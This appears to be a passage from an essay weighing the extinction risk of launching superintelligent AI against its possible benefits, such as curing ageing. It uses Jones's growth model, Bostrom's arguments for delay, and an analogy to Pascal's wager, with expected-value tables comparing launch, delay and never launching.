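Jones reached a related result before Bostrom, in the growth paper published in a journal in 2024. He asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing, which economists measure with a number for risk aversion. If it stops quickly, the society should accept very little risk. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 percent risk at a risk aversion of 2, and a 2.6 percent risk at 3.

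The answer changes if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People tire of extra possessions much sooner than of extra years. A person who might die of cancer or of an AI disaster also has reason to care about the total chance of dying. The last column below discounts only the medical claim, by a factor of ten.

| Risk aversion | Risk worth taking if death rates stay the same | If AI halves them | If there is a 10% chance that AI halves them |
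|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 5.1% |

Most of the willingness to gamble in Jones's model therefore comes from the medical benefits, and most of it disappears when those benefits become doubtful. The same tenfold discount affected Bostrom's simple model far less because the potential benefit there was 1,400 years of life. Jones's model has a smaller benefit and already includes some time discounting.

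In Jones's model, caring more about the future does not guarantee caution. If AI brings infinite consumption but leaves death rates unchanged, lowering the rate of time discounting reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2 and to 0.9 percent at 3. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in both cases, because every later generation would live twice as long and a planner who values those generations has more to gain.

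This result relies on comparing the gamble with never using AI, which assumes that if this generation declines, all later ones go without the cures too. If a safer launch 50 years later would give later generations the same long lives, they lose very little from the delay and gain a great deal from the lower risk. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best from this standpoint if they make extinction less likely. Jones acknowledges that it may be right to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further, and that his cutoffs apply only after that.

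The argument from wealth also depends on what would happen without AI. In Jones's simplest model, the economy grows only while AI is running. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extended that model by adding growth of 2 percent a year without AI. In one case, this shortened the best period for running a risky AI system from 37 years to 15.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same danger in both cases. But he notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lower the cutoffs. The reader who objected to Bostrom's footnote also relied on the judgement that extinction is worse.

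### Two arguments from one percent

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* explains that the wager is supposed to work even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible benefits of belief are so vast. The wager's best-known difficulty is the many-gods objection. Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way, and a person can't follow both Pascal and the imam. The rival god needn't be one that anybody worships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't.

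Arguments about AI can clash in the same way:

- Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that superintelligence kills everybody, nobody should launch it, because eight billion lives are at stake.
- Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that superintelligence cures ageing, somebody should launch it now, because eight billion people could each live for another 1,400 years.

Either argument sounds decisive when heard alone. Each assigns a small probability to the outcome it concerns and implicitly assigns none to the other. According to *Final paper for PHIL321*, the philosopher Neil Manson generalized the many-gods objection in 2002, arguing that a catastrophic threat can't oblige anyone to adopt a remedy unless they know the remedy won't be catastrophic too. Supporters of speed can raise this point against a permanent ban, and supporters of caution can raise it against using superintelligence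 to defeat death.

In Pascal's case the rival prizes are infinite, and ordinary arithmetic can't rank them. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) call the many-gods objection a formal problem, not a substantive one, and argue that a version of Pascal's reasoning still gives people a reason to pay special attention to infinite consequences. With AI the stakes are finite, at least if one counts lives and years, so the rival arguments don't cancel, just as Leben's two extinction risks didn't. Both arguments have to go into one calculation, with one set of probabilities and one way of valuing the results.

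The probabilities of AI's dangers and benefits are also more closely linked than those of rival gods. The claims that AI could kill everybody and that it could cure ageing both depend on AI becoming very powerful, whereas someone can believe in one god and think another was invented. Anyone who gives the danger a 1 percent chance and the cure almost none, or the reverse, should be able to explain the difference.

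If the reader accepts both figures, a launch has a 1 percent chance of killing everybody, a 1 percent chance of giving everybody 1,400 years, and a 98 percent chance of changing nothing. For now, the alternative is never to launch.

| What counts | Expected gain per living person | Expected loss per living person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, all years equally | 13.6 years | 0.4 years | Launch |
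| People now alive, with 3% time discounting | 0.14 years | 0.18 years | Never launch |
| People now alive and the next 20 generations, all years equally | 13.6 years | 15.0 years | Never launch |

(The last row assumes that each later generation is as large as the present one and lives an ordinary 73 years whether or not anyone launches now.)

All three rows use the same probabilities. The winner changes because the reader counts different people or weights later years differently. Discounting both claims further by the same factor would not change the winner in any row. For example, cutting both probabilities from 1 percent to one in a million would shrink every gain and loss ten thousandfold.

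The comparison changes again if a delay is possible. If all years count equally, a one-year delay shortens the lives of people now alive by about 0.11 years on average, because nearly 0.8 percent of them would die during it and lose their 1 percent chance of a long life. The delay is worthwhile if safety work halves the risk in that year, which saves 0.2 years per person, but not if it removes only a tenth of the risk, which saves 0.04 years. The choice therefore depends on how much safety work would reduce the risk, and neither slogan includes that information.

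The rest is a matter of values. The argument for launching is stronger if only people now alive count, if a year of life many centuries away matters as much as next year, and if a person goes on benefiting from extra life long after an ordinary lifespan. The case for caution is stronger if people not yet born count and could have the same cures later, or if the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Someone who believes that nobody may expose others to such a risk without their consent has a further reason to wait, which holds whether the expected gain is 13.6 years or 1,360.
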